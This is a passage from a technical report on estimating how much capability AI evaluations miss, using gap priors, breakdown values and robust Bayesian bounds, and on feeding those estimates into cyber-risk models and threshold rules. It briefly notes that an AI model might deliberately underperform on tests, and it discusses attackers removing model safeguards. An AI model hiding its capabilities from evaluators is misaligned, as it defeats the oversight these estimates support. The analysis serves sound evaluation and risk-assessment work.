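Lengthening the test from 200 tasks to 2,000 changes the probability by less than one percentage point. In an ordinary problem, a hundred times as much data makes the posterior about ten times narrower. *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) notes that in problems like this one the posterior typically stops narrowing at a fixed width.

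The estimate can also settle on the wrong value. As the noise vanishes, the score approaches θ − g. The analyst adds the assumed mean gap to it, so the error in the estimate tends to

assumed mean gap − true gap.

If this AI model's true gap is 1.5, its latent capability is 66%, but the analyst's estimate is 41% and will stay there however many questions the evaluators add.

Statisticians call such a problem partially identified, meaning that even unlimited data would only narrow the unknown to a set of values. Here the set is everything at or above the true success rate of the tested set-up. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, gives the example of a study that tested blood samples from 787 people for HIV and got 699 negative results and 52 positive ones, with 36 results missing. The share of the sample with HIV could be anything from 6.6%, if all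 the missing results were negative, to 11.2%, if they were all positive. Gustafson shows that if an analyst starts by treating every possible share of positives among the missing results as equally likely, no dataset will change that belief. A larger study with the same proportion of missing results would fix the two ends of the range more precisely without favouring any value between them. In the AI case, the missing test results correspond to the elicitation gap.

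Under a normal prior on θ, a score of 30% lowered the expected gap from 0.5 to 0.42, an apparent exception to this rule. The drop comes from the analyst's belief that high values of θ are unlikely, and adding tasks does not make the drop larger.

In *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, Moon and Schorfheide (2012) find that, in very large samples, a Bayesian interval of the most probable values leaves out part of the range that the data allow, while a frequentist confidence interval extends slightly beyond that range. In the running example, the 95% Bayesian interval runs from 30% to 66%, ignoring sampling noise, while a frequentist interval that allows for the noise in 200 tasks runs from 25% to 100%. The 66% upper limit comes entirely from the gap prior.

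Scores cannot show which of two gap priors is wrong. According to a theorem in *Identification and Forecasting in Mortality Models*, two Bayesian analysts who share a likelihood and agree about the part of the problem that the data inform will predict the same data, even if they disagree about the rest. For example, if two analysts have flat priors on θ but one assumes a mean gap of 0.5 and the other 1.0, they will expect the same scores from every test but draw different conclusions about θ from those scores.

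### When the assumed gap is too small

With a flat prior on θ and an exponential gap with mean m, the probability that the AI model in the running example has passed the threshold is

P(θ > 0) = e^(−0.847/m).

The probability is 0.184 if the mean gap is 0.5 and 0.429 if it is 1.0. An analyst who assumes 0.5 when the true mean is 1.0 therefore reports less than half the real probability.

This mistake would barely change the usual measures of accuracy. Gustafson judges a prior by drawing the true values from one distribution, estimating them with a prior that may differ from it, and averaging the squared error over many draws. If the true gaps have a mean of 1.0 and the analyst assumes 0.5, the root-mean-square error is 1.12 on the log-odds scale. Even the correct prior would give an error of 1.00, because individual gaps vary too much to predict well. The wrong prior increases the error by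 only 12%, but 22% of AI models are more capable than an upper limit that the analyst expected only 5% to exceed.

An error in the assumed mean gap also shifts the estimate for every AI model in the same direction, so averaging over more models doesn't reduce it. If the assumed mean is 0.5 too low, the estimated average capability is also 0.5 too low. Independent variation in the gaps partly cancels out in the average, so with ten models and a standard deviation of 0.5, the resulting error in average capability has a standard deviation of about 0.16.

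### When the tail is wrong

Gap priors with the same mean can assign very different probabilities to rare, large gaps. The table compares three such priors, each with a mean of 0.5. The lognormal here has a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, so it has a fatter tail than the one in the earlier comparison of shapes.

| Gap prior | Chance that a model scoring 30% could reach 50% | Chance that a model scoring 10% could reach 50% |
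|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 0.176 | 0.0005 |
| Exponential | 0.184 | 0.012 |
| Lognormal | 0.152 | 0.024 |

The choice of prior shape hardly affects the estimate for the model scoring 30%. A model scoring 10% needs a gap of 2.2 to reach the threshold, and the lognormal makes that about fifty times as probable as the half-normal does. The lognormal gives the lowest of the three probabilities at a score of 30% but the highest at 10%, so an analyst cannot pick one shape as the cautious choice for every score.

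Past gains are unlikely to show which shape is correct. Even with 30 precisely measured gaps, the analyst would see none above 2.2 about 69% of the time if the exponential were correct, and 48% of the time if the lognormal were. A data set with no large gaps is therefore compatible with all three shapes. Because a very small probability for a low-scoring model reflects the assumed tail, the analyst should report it as a range across several shapes.

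### How past gains can mislead

Measured gains reflect only the elicitation methods available at the time. A prior built before anyone gave language models tools would have included no gains from tools. If someone invents a comparable method within the reference actor's time limit, the prior will underestimate the gap, probably for many AI models at once.

Analysts also have to extrapolate gains from public benchmarks to the hazardous tasks that concern them, and gains may not transfer even between two kinds of security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares AI models on Cybench, which tests attacks, and BOTS v1, which tests defence. On Cybench, success rose with spending, because a larger budget typically allowed longer exploration, more commands and more chances to recover. On BOTS v1, more spending and tool use brought no meaningful improvement. A gap prior based on the defensive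 test would have greatly underestimated the gap on the offensive one.

McFadyen and colleagues found that the most effective elicitation method also varied. Splitting the tokens across parallel attempts helped most on benchmarks of separate questions, and least on those where the AI model works in an environment that keeps its state, such as a computer terminal. Most hacking is closer to the second kind. Hazardous tasks may also provoke refusals that ordinary programming tasks do not, so removing the refusals could reveal a gap that no public benchmark would show.

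The analyst can at least assume a limit on how much the mean gap differs between public and hazardous tasks. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, treats a similar problem, in which a policy's effect in the target population lies within a fixed distance of its effect in the studied population. Suppose the mean gap is 0.5 on public tasks and could be up to 0.3 higher or lower on hazardous ones. In the running example, the probability of having passed the threshold then lies between 0.014 and 0.347. The analyst has to choose the limit by judgement, since data from public tasks cannot supply it.

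Gaps may also grow with capability. The evidence from scaffolds was mixed, but McFadyen and colleagues conclude that tests with fixed token budgets can understate newer models' capability by more than older models'. If each extra unit of latent capability adds 0.25 to the gap, scores rise by only 0.75 for every unit of real progress. Although the trend in the scores will look smooth throughout, an analyst who fits a constant gap to one generation will underestimate a generation one unit more capable by 0.25, and one three units more capable by 0.75.

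An AI model that deliberately underperforms in tests would have a further gap, which gains measured on cooperative models cannot predict.

### When the assumed gap is too large

A very large gap prior also causes problems, though an analyst might choose one as a precaution against these risks. Suppose an agency investigates every AI model with at least a 25% chance of being able to reach a success rate of 50%. The table uses exponentially distributed gaps and a flat prior on θ.

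| Assumed mean gap | P(θ > 0) for a score of 10% | P(θ > 0) for a score of 30% | Lowest score that triggers an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.184 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.111 | 0.429 | 20% |
| 2.0 | 0.333 | 0.655 | 6% |

If the true mean gap is 0.5 and the agency assumes 1.0, it will investigate models that score as low as 20%, although a model with that score has only a 6% chance of being able to reach 50%. If it assumes 2.0, it will investigate almost any model that can solve a few of the tasks.

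A gap prior with a large mean also hides differences between AI models. With a mean gap of 0.5, the model scoring 30% is 15 times as likely to have passed the threshold as the one scoring 10%. With a mean of 2.0, it is only twice as likely. The agency then has little basis for deciding which model to examine first, even though their test scores were clearly different.

An oversized prior can also last a long time, because small measured gains may only mean that few people tried to improve the scores.

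### The mean gap at which the conclusion changes

Instead of defending one prior, the analyst can start from the conclusion and ask how large the mean gap would have to be to overturn it. Economists call this the breakdown value. For an exponential gap and a flat prior on θ, solving the formula for m gives

breakdown value = distance from the score to the threshold / ln(1/q),

where q is the probability at which the conclusion changes. In the running example the distance is 0.847. The breakdown value is 0.37 for a probability of 10%, 0.61 for 25% and 1.22 for 50%.

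An analyst who assumes a mean gap of 0.5 can therefore say that the probability is below 25%, but a slightly higher mean would not support that claim. How much this matters depends on how the model was originally elicited. METR improved on its own specialists' scaffold by 0.36, while the differences measured from simple or minimal scaffolds were 1.21 and 1.40. If the score of 30% came from a minimal scaffold, a mean gap below 0.61 would be hard to defend.

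Breakdown values in this range depend much less on the shape of the gap prior than the small tail probabilities do. With a half-normal gap, the breakdown values for 10% and 25% are 0.41 and 0.59. Breakdown values are also easier to judge, because a reader who distrusts every proposed prior may still have a view on whether the average gap could be as large as 0.6.

### Allowing for a prior that is wholly wrong

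A breakdown value varies one number while keeping the rest of the gap prior fixed. Robust Bayesian statistics offers a way to allow for errors of any kind. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) describes the contamination approach, which Berger and Berliner introduced in 1986. The analyst replaces the single prior with a whole class of priors,

(1 − k) × chosen prior + k × any other distribution,

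where k is the probability that the chosen prior is wholly wrong. The result is the range of answers across the class.

With k at 10%, the worst case is that the other distribution puts all its weight on gaps just large enough to cross the threshold. In the running example this gives

0.9 × 0.184 + 0.1 = 0.265,

using the unrounded value of 0.1837. In the best case, the other distribution contains only small gaps and the probability is 0.165. The conclusion that the probability is below 25% survives at the chosen prior but fails in the worst case.

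The calculation is this simple only because the prior on θ is flat. Under a normal prior, the score can change the weight on each component, and the worst case for the running example rises from 0.126 to 0.211.

Such changes in weight are not evidence about the gap, though they can look like it. In the HIV study, Gustafson gave equal prior weight to two assumptions, one that results were missing at random and one that allowed any pattern. The data raised the weight on the first assumption to 79%, although nobody can test it with those data. The change depends only on the number of people and the number of missing results. The first assumption gained weight because fewer than 5% of the results were missing, and the prior Gustafson had paired with it made such a small share more likely. An analyst who gives equal prior weight to mean gaps of 0.5 and 2.0, with the usual normal prior on θ, will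 see a similar effect. A score of 30% raises the weight on the smaller gap to 63%, only because the score is close to what the analyst expected from a well-elicited model.

Gustafson also measured how such a mixture affects error. In the HIV example, it reduced the typical error by 16% when the true parameter values were drawn from the same mixture, so that the missing-at-random assumption held half the time. When the assumption never held, the mixture increased the error by 12%. An analyst might similarly give some weight to the possibility that elicitation was complete and the gap is zero. With a flat prior on θ and half the weight on a zero gap, the probability in the running example falls from 0.184 to 0.092, but the analyst cannot tell from the score whether this optimism is justified.

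Taking the worst case can also overcorrect. With 10% contamination, the probability that a model scoring 10% has passed the threshold rises from 0.012 to 0.111. The model scoring 30% was 15 times as likely as that model to have passed, and is now only 2.4 times as likely. For low-scoring models, almost all of the worst-case probability comes from k, which the analyst made up.

Lim identifies a subtler problem. In his example, a policy's effect in the study population is −2 or +2 with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of that. The decision maker also believes that the target effect averages zero. Before any data are seen, the worst-case expected loss from always approving the policy is zero. But if the decision maker waits for the result and then picks the worst prior for it, the average worst-case loss is positive, and it grows as the study becomes more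 reliable. This happens because the two possible results have different worst priors, and combining them produces beliefs that the decision maker had ruled out.

Lim therefore recommends choosing the worst case after seeing the data only if, roughly, the priors do not link one range that the data would allow to another. They may still restrict what is plausible within each range. Contamination can be set up to meet this condition. An agency that also requires its errors to cancel out across all possible scores would violate it, and should choose its decision rule before the test.

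### Breakdown frontiers

The analyst may doubt both the mean gap and the rest of the prior. A breakdown frontier handles two doubts at once by showing which combinations of errors a conclusion can survive. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) defines it as the weakest set of assumptions under which a specific conclusion still holds. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) gives the procedure for the conclusion that a policy had a positive effect:

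1. Choose a number for each assumption that measures how badly it might fail.
2. Calculate the lowest effect compatible with the data for each pair of numbers.
3. Mark the pairs for which this lowest effect is still above zero. The edge of the marked region is the frontier.

For an AI score, the conclusion might be that the probability of having passed the threshold is below 25%. The two numbers are the mean gap m and the contamination k, and the analyst needs the highest probability instead of the lowest effect. The conclusion survives as long as

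(1 − k)e^(−0.847/m) + k < 0.25.

The table gives the frontier for this conclusion and for a weaker one.

| Mean gap | Contamination at which "below 25%" fails | Contamination at which "below 50%" fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 47% |
| 0.4 | 15% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 0.8% | 34% |
| 1.0 | Fails without any | 12.5% |

At a mean gap of 0.5, an analyst can defend "below 25%" if 95% sure of the prior, but not if only 90% sure. "Below 50%" is much safer, since it holds even if the mean gap is twice as large and the prior has a 10% chance of being completely wrong.

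Acerenza and Rosas calculated frontiers for the one-sided error model, using data on 43 rice producers in the Philippines from 1990 to 1997. The frontiers are expressed in two numbers, the largest difference between the assumed and true density curves for the noise and the largest such difference for the inefficiency. Assuming exponentially distributed inefficiency, a farm with the median total error had an estimated efficiency of 0.835. The weaker conclusion that its efficiency was at least 0.70 held with an error of up to 0.128 in the noise curve if the inefficiency curve was exactly right, and up to 0.043 if the inefficiency curve could be off by 0.10. The conclusion that its efficiency was at least 0.80 held with a noise-curve error of only up to 0.028 if the inefficiency curve was exactly right, and allowed no error in the noise curve if the inefficiency curve could be off by 0.10.

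They also report that the conclusion "at least as high as the estimate" failed everywhere in the data once they allowed any error. This was inevitable because the lower bound starts at the estimate and falls as soon as the assumptions weaken. The frontiers are useful only for conclusions that the estimate satisfies with some margin. Differences between density curves are hard to interpret, as Acerenza and Rosas acknowledge. An analyst of AI scores will probably find a mean gap and a percentage of contamination easier to explain.

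### Bounds that need no gap prior

The analyst can also report what follows from the score alone, as econometricians do when they estimate the whole range of values that the data allow instead of a single value within it. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) points out that a Bayesian analysis of the range needs no prior on the unidentified quantity. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which the posterior for the range converges to the true range as the sample grows.

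In the running example, the range is 30% and above, or 25% and above after allowing for sampling noise at the 95% level. A longer test would move the 25% figure closer to the true success rate of the tested set-up. But the range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so without a prior the probability that θ exceeds 0 could be anything from 0 to 1. The analyst can still report that the AI model has passed the threshold if its gap is above 0.847, and let readers judge how likely that is.

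The analyst can assume only the mean of the gap instead of a full prior. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds a value a is at most its mean divided by a. With a mean gap of 0.5 and a flat prior on θ, the probability in the running example is at most 0.5/0.847, or 0.59. If the analyst also assumes that larger gaps are never more likely than smaller ones, the limit halves to 0.295. For the AI model that scored 10%, the two limits are 0.23 and 0.11. The three specific shapes gave 0.0005 to 0.024, so those low probabilities came mostly from the assumed shapes.

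*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) explains the choice between estimating a range and using a prior. The range does not depend on additional assumptions, while a prior can improve the estimate if it contains useful information. Reporting both results lets readers see how much the prior contributes.

### Testing the prior against the data

An analyst can also check whether the data contradict the gap prior. A prior-data conflict occurs when the prior puts all its weight on values that make the observed data very unlikely (*Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference*, 2022). The standard check, developed by Evans and Moshonov, calculates the probability, under the prior, of a result at least as surprising as the observed one.

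This check works poorly with a single score. With a flat prior on θ, every score is equally expected, so none can be surprising. With the usual normal prior on θ and a mean gap of 0.5, a score of 2% or lower has a probability of only about 0.8%, so it would be surprising. But the analyst could not tell whether the gap prior was too small or the prior on θ too high. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) instead measures how far the data move the posterior away from the prior. With one score and a flat prior on θ, the data do not move the posterior for the gap at all, so this check could never detect a problem with the gap prior.

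Measured gains are more useful because each is a lower bound on the original gap. The table gives the probability, under each of the three priors with a mean of 0.5, that the gap is at least as large as each of the three post-release gains.

| Post-release gain | Half-normal | Exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (GPT-4, METR's scaffold) | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 1.40 (GPT-5.6 Sol, two settings) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
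| 3.84 (GPT-4 Turbo, Naptime) | About one in a billion | 0.0005 | 0.006 |

If the two GPT-4 Turbo scores came from the same version, the Naptime result all but rules out the half-normal prior, under which a gap that large would be extremely unlikely even as the largest among a million AI models. The evidence against the exponential prior is weaker, because Barnett and Thiergart chose the example for its size. If it was the largest gap among 100 models, the probability of one that large is 4.5%. The three gains together have a probability of about 0.1% under the exponential prior, but the two other than Naptime have a probability of 13%. The invented mean of 0.5 therefore looks too low for a mixture of evaluations like these, but the evidence is mainly one hand-picked case.

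*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) observes that a conflict between the prior and the data sometimes needs no response because the data overwhelm the prior. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) similarly treats it as wrong to continue with a contradicted prior unless there are enough data to overwhelm it. Test scores never overwhelm a gap prior, so an analyst whose check finds a conflict has to change the prior.

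A flat prior would avoid the problem only by making the check useless. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* works through an example in which a uniform prior gives a tail probability of 1 for any data. Pure censoring amounts to a flat prior on the gap, so it would pass the check whatever gains people later measured.

*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* suggests preparing a sequence of increasingly broad priors before seeing the data, then moving through it until the conflict disappears. For the elicitation gap, the analyst might start with an exponential prior with a mean of 0.5, then try a lognormal with the same mean, then a lognormal with a mean of 1.0. Writing down this order and the tail probability that triggers each move in advance keeps the analyst from choosing the replacement that gives the most convenient estimate.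 *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) extends conflict checks to whole classes of priors, so an analyst could test a contaminated gap prior as well as a single one.

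## Using the estimate in a risk model

A distribution for latent capability becomes useful to a decision-maker once a risk model converts it into an estimate of harm. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has published a method that starts from benchmark scores. Its three papers treat the score as the capability itself, but a distribution would fit easily into the method.

### From a benchmark score to expected harm

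In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot on one step of an attack, in which a criminal group creates malware and installs it on a large company's systems. They showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench, in order of difficulty. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its language model could solve.

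The researchers gave the chance of success without a model as 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The last range is wide because the experts worked in two groups that disagreed. One group thought such a model would greatly help criminals with limited technical skills. The other thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence that a model can help with the messy work of real malware development. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question.

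Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extend this to a whole attack. They calculate

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The modelers first estimate each factor for a world without useful AI. They then choose a risk indicator for each factor, a measurement that gives indirect evidence about it. In practice, the indicator is a benchmark score. Experts estimate the factor at about five levels of the indicator, giving a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers.

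A Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others, connects the indicators to the factors. Monte Carlo sampling produces the final distribution. In each of many rounds, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model that played five different experts. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, where the human experts predicted much larger increases in harm than the model did, in places more than ten times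 as large. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Replacing the score with a distribution

In the cyber study, the benchmark score is a root node in the network, meaning it depends on no other node. Its value is the hardest benchmark task the AI model can solve. Murray and colleagues used fixed values for this node, but they note that it can instead hold a distribution that reflects uncertainty about capability.

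The Cybench estimate started from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of 37 tasks, or about 20. Counting the five untested tasks as failures gave 20 out of 42, and the model was assumed to be able to solve the 20 easiest. The hardest indicator task in that range was number 19, so that task was assigned a probability of 100%.

To include the elicitation gap, the analyst draws a gap in each Monte Carlo round, adds it to the score on the log-odds scale, and finds the hardest indicator task within the new range. The values in the table assume an exponential gap with mean 0.5 (the invented value from the running example) and no sampling noise.

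| Hardest indicator task within reach | Place in order of difficulty | Probability in the study | Probability with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth Linguist | 19 | 100% | 54% |
| Partial Tenacity | 24 | 0% | 15% |
| Data Siege | 26 | 0% | 27% |
| Shuffled AES | 34 | 0% | 1% |
| EzMaze | 35 | 0% | 2% |
| Randsubware | 38 | 0% | 1% |

With this gap prior, there is a 46% chance that the network should be using the experts' answers for a harder task.

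How an analyst summarises the score can matter as much as the gap. Under this method, experts imagine an AI model that solves the named task more than 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 99% of the easy Cybench tasks but only about half of the medium ones. If only reliable successes count, the right indicator task is number 11 instead of number 19. The score on the study's other benchmark, BountyBench, came from an older OpenAI system because newer results were not available. The researchers say this probably led them to underestimate the effect of current AI.

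The analyst should also check the experts' answers and correct any inconsistencies before spreading probability across several tasks. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from an AI model that could solve a harder task, which makes no sense if it can also solve all the easier ones. If such answers aren't corrected, allowing for hidden capability could lower the estimated risk.

### One gap behind many estimates

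Murray and colleagues assume accurate evaluations and leave under-elicitation to future work. They expect that an explicit term for it, whether it comes from lack of effort or from deliberate underperformance by the AI model, "would dominate any other parameter", but they did not test this prediction. In the cyber study, the disagreement between human and simulated experts was larger than the effect of a moderate elicitation gap. But a hidden gap pushes every estimate in the same direction, while errors in separate factors can partly cancel.

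The network must therefore draw the gap once per round and use that value throughout. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the chance of success at each is 30% if the score is accurate and 50% if the AI model has hidden capability. Suppose also that the two cases are equally likely. With one shared draw, the attack succeeds 1.7% of the time. Separate draws at each step would understate the risk by about 40%, putting it at 1.0%, because five favourable draws in a row are rare.

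The gaps are probably correlated across benchmarks and scenarios. If better scaffolding would raise the AI model's score on Cybench, it would probably raise its score on BountyBench too, so the two root nodes need a common parent. The gaps should still differ between scenarios because the attackers differ. The amateur fraudster in the cyber study has several days and up to $1,000, while the group behind one of the other attacks resembles ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. These descriptions provide most of the details needed for a reference elicitation, and they imply a larger θ for the professionals. An analyst can model this as a shared gap plus an extra amount for better-resourced attackers.

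### Why the average gap is not enough

Adding the average gap to the score and running the risk model once gives the right expected harm only if harm rises linearly with θ. If harm rises more and more steeply, this method underestimates expected harm, because above-average gaps raise harm by more than below-average gaps lower it.

Suppose harm grows as exp(θ), so that each unit of capability multiplies it by 2.7. With a flat prior on θ and no sampling noise, the expected harm is the harm at the raw score multiplied by the average of e^g. For an exponential gap with mean m, this average is

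1/(1 − m), if m is below 1.

A mean gap of 0.5 doubles the expected harm. If the mean gap is 1 or more, the expected harm is infinite, because harm grows at least as fast as the probability of large gaps shrinks. With a lognormal gap, the expected harm is infinite for any mean.

Real harm is limited because there are only so many companies to attack. The table shows the effect of capping harm at a multiple of its value at the raw score. The mean gap is 0.5 in every row, and the lognormal has a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale.

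| Gap | Cap of 10 times | Cap of 100 times | Cap of 1,000 times | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap only | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Half-normal | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Exponential | 1.90 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Lognormal | 1.90 | 2.5 | 3.7 | Infinite |

The cap hardly matters with a half-normal or exponential gap prior, but the result depends mainly on the cap with a lognormal one, so the analyst then has to justify the cap as carefully as the prior. The usual normal prior on θ would lower the ratios and make even the lognormal ratio finite, but only because it rules out very high capability in advance.

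The shape of the gap's distribution matters far less when harm is proportional to the success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. For an AI model scoring 30%, adding the average gap gives an estimated success rate of 41.4%, and averaging over the whole exponential distribution gives 41.5%.

A full risk model includes both bounded relationships, such as the chance that an attack step succeeds, and unbounded ones. The number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage have no natural maximum on the scale the experts use. In the cyber study, the human experts disagreed much more about these unbounded quantities, and the disagreement grew with the difficulty of the task. The effect of a large gap is therefore most uncertain for the unbounded quantities, where it could do the most harm.

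Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risk when damage has a fat tail, because they ask experts about the average rather than rare extremes. They recommend modelling such extremes separately. A risk model with both a fat-tailed gap and fat-tailed damage should report the probability that harm exceeds a stated amount, because the average harm may be unstable.

### Counting the gap twice

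Experts who estimate the harm from an AI model with a given score may already allow for better elicitation. If an expert thinks "it scored 30% in the test, but criminals will get more out of it", the estimate already includes a gap. An analyst who then adds a gap prior counts the same hidden capability twice. Suppose harm grows as exp(θ) and the expert has added 0.5 to θ without saying so, which multiplies the estimate by 1.65. Applying the exponential gap prior multiplies it by another 2.0, for a total of 3.3.

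The pilot shows how easily this could happen. Murray and colleagues told the experts that the attacker could use the AI model in any way, including with tools and a scaffold. The experts asked whether the model could solve the task once or consistently, and whether it needed one attempt or several. The researchers noticed that the experts were answering with slightly different assumptions.

The risk estimate can also be too low. The more sceptical experts argued that using a language model within an efficient framework is a rare skill, and they discounted the benchmark result because they expected criminals to be worse at elicitation than the evaluators. If the reference elicitation already describes what a particular criminal group can achieve, applying that discount again would count the same limitation twice.

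The later method paper removes some of this ambiguity. Its standard is nine successes in ten on the named task, and experts are to assume that the AI model will usually fail on anything harder. An expert who takes this literally is giving an estimate for a known θ, so the analyst can add the gap at the root node without counting it twice. The instructions should still include an explicit statement, "Assume that the attacker gets exactly this performance from the model, and no more." The analyst can then get a separate estimate of the gap from people who know about elicitation, who may not be the same experts.

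A simple check is to give some experts the same performance level twice, described once as the result of an afternoon's testing and once as the result of three months of expert work. Experts whose estimates of harm differ between the two are still adjusting for the gap, despite the instruction. For published estimates with no stated assumption about how the score was elicited, the analyst can only calculate the risk with and without the gap and report both.

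### How long the actor has access

The relevant gap depends on how long people can keep working on the AI model. If a company offers it through an online service and withdraws it after a year, only improvements found within that year matter. If the weights are public or stolen, nobody can recall them, and anyone who has them can also fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards.

Suppose that the mean gap is 0.5 at release and grows by 0.4 a year, which is within the range implied by Lifland and colleagues' tentative forecast. For an AI model scoring 30%, with an exponential gap and a flat prior on θ, the probability that an actor could reach 50% is:

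| Time since release | Mean gap | Probability of reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 0.50 | 18% |
| 4 months | 0.63 | 26% |
| 1 year | 0.90 | 39% |
| 3 years | 1.70 | 61% |

The four-month row might describe a developer that repeats its tests every three months and needs another month to restrict access. The three-year row better fits models with public weights, though growth may slow within that time as improvements run out.

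A risk model should match the gap to the quantity it predicts. The SaferAI papers estimate harm over a year, so a model of that harm should use each month's gap for that month's attacks. Using December's gap for the whole year would overstate the harm. But to predict whether anyone will be able to pass a threshold during the year, the model should use December's gap.

Access also depends on safeguards. The cyber study assumes that attackers can use all of the AI model's capabilities, and Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That probability should stay separate from the gap. Otherwise the analyst could count the same safeguards twice, first by treating a score lowered by refusals as low capability, and again by multiplying by the probability of access.

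### Noticing too late

The ability to withdraw an AI model helps only if somebody notices that it has become dangerous. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* treats testing as a way to estimate a lower bound on how dangerous an AI system is. Under its assumptions, AI systems become steadily more dangerous along a single scale. Evaluators have tests for different levels of danger, and any test may miss an ability that the system has. The estimate is the highest level that any test has detected.

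If the true level is y and the tests have sensitivity r(u) at level u, the probability that the estimate is no higher than x is

exp(−∫ₓ^y r(u) du).

For a series of tests with constant sensitivity k, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than d is e^(−kd), for any d smaller than y. This is an exponential distribution with a mean of about 1/k, the same form as the gap in the running example. A mean of 0.5 corresponds to a sensitivity of 2, although in this model the shortfall comes from imperfect tests and not only from poor elicitation.

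The paper simulates a scale from 0 to 10, with a danger threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. The numbers are illustrative. The simulation compares two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, then repeats the comparison with almost no testing above level 6.

| Tests | Coverage above level 6 | Chance of missing the crossing | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
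| More sensitive | Same as below | Close to zero | 0.5 steps |
| Less sensitive | Same as below | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| More sensitive | Almost none | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Less sensitive | Almost none | 40% | 1.27 steps |

For the less sensitive tests, the average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when coverage gets worse. This average leaves out the 40% of cases in which nobody notices the crossing, so reporting it alone would make the weaker testing programme look better.

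In the simulations, while sensitivity is constant, the estimate is below the true level by a roughly constant amount, so the trend in the estimates looks right. The gap starts to grow only when danger passes the last well-tested level. Testing only for extreme danger does not solve the problem, because the estimate is then far too low when systems reach the threshold. The paper recommends dividing the effort between tests just above the current estimate and tests for much more severe dangers.

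The model excludes false positives, so it cannot represent contamination or cheating. It also assumes that dangers fall in a single order, which is doubtful because an AI model may be good at hacking and poor at biology. A risk model should still add the detection delay to the exposure period. If it takes six months to discover that an AI model has passed the threshold and one month to restrict access, attackers have seven months to use it.

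### Fixed margins and quantiles

METR and Davidson et al. both proposed leaving a safety margin for later improvements in elicitation. The simplest version adds a fixed amount to every score. A margin of 20 percentage points would treat a score of 30% as 50%, and a score of 5% as 25%. On the log-odds scale, these margins are 0.85 and 1.85. If the gap between measured and true capability is exponentially distributed with mean 0.5, it would exceed the margin 18% of the time in the first case and 2.5% in the second. A fixed margin therefore gives much less protection for the AI model closer to the threshold.

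Expressing the margin as a multiple of training computation has a similar problem. In the two benchmark comparisons used earlier to convert computation into log-odds, five times the computation corresponds to gains of about 0.27 and 0.44. Under the same gap prior, the chances that the gap exceeds those margins are 59% and 41%, respectively.

A quantile rule instead fixes the probability of exceeding the margin. The agency chooses a probability, such as 5%, and requires that the latent capability have no more than that chance of passing the threshold. For an exponential gap with mean m and a flat prior on θ,

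95% upper bound = s + m ln 20.

With a mean of 0.5, the margin is 1.50 in log-odds. An AI model that scores 30% has an upper bound of about 66%, and the bound is under 50% only for scores below about 18%.

As long as the gap prior stays the same, the quantile rule is just a fixed margin in log-odds. Its advantage is that the margin changes with the quality of the elicitation. The mean gaps in the table for an expert team and a minimal scaffold are invented.

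| Original elicitation | Mean gap | Upper bound for a score of 30% | Highest score that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team, several scaffolds | 0.2 | 44% | 35% |
| Running example | 0.5 | 66% | 18% |
| Minimal scaffold | 1.0 | 90% | 5% |

The quantile rule gives developers a reason to elicit thoroughly, because careless testing increases the margin as well as lowering the score. With a fixed margin, a developer can pass more easily by testing carelessly and getting a low score. The incentive works only if somebody outside the company checks the elicitation records, since a developer could otherwise claim to have made more effort than it did.

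The 5% figure makes sense if the agency judges that missing a dangerous AI model would be 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. A stricter probability, such as 1%, makes the result depend more on the shape of the gap prior. For a score of 30%, the half-normal, exponential and fat-tailed lognormal priors give 95% bounds between 59% and 67%, but their 99% bounds range from 68% to 91%. An agency that uses a 99% bound should therefore compare several shapes. At either level, it should report the breakdown value, which is the mean gap at which the decision would change.

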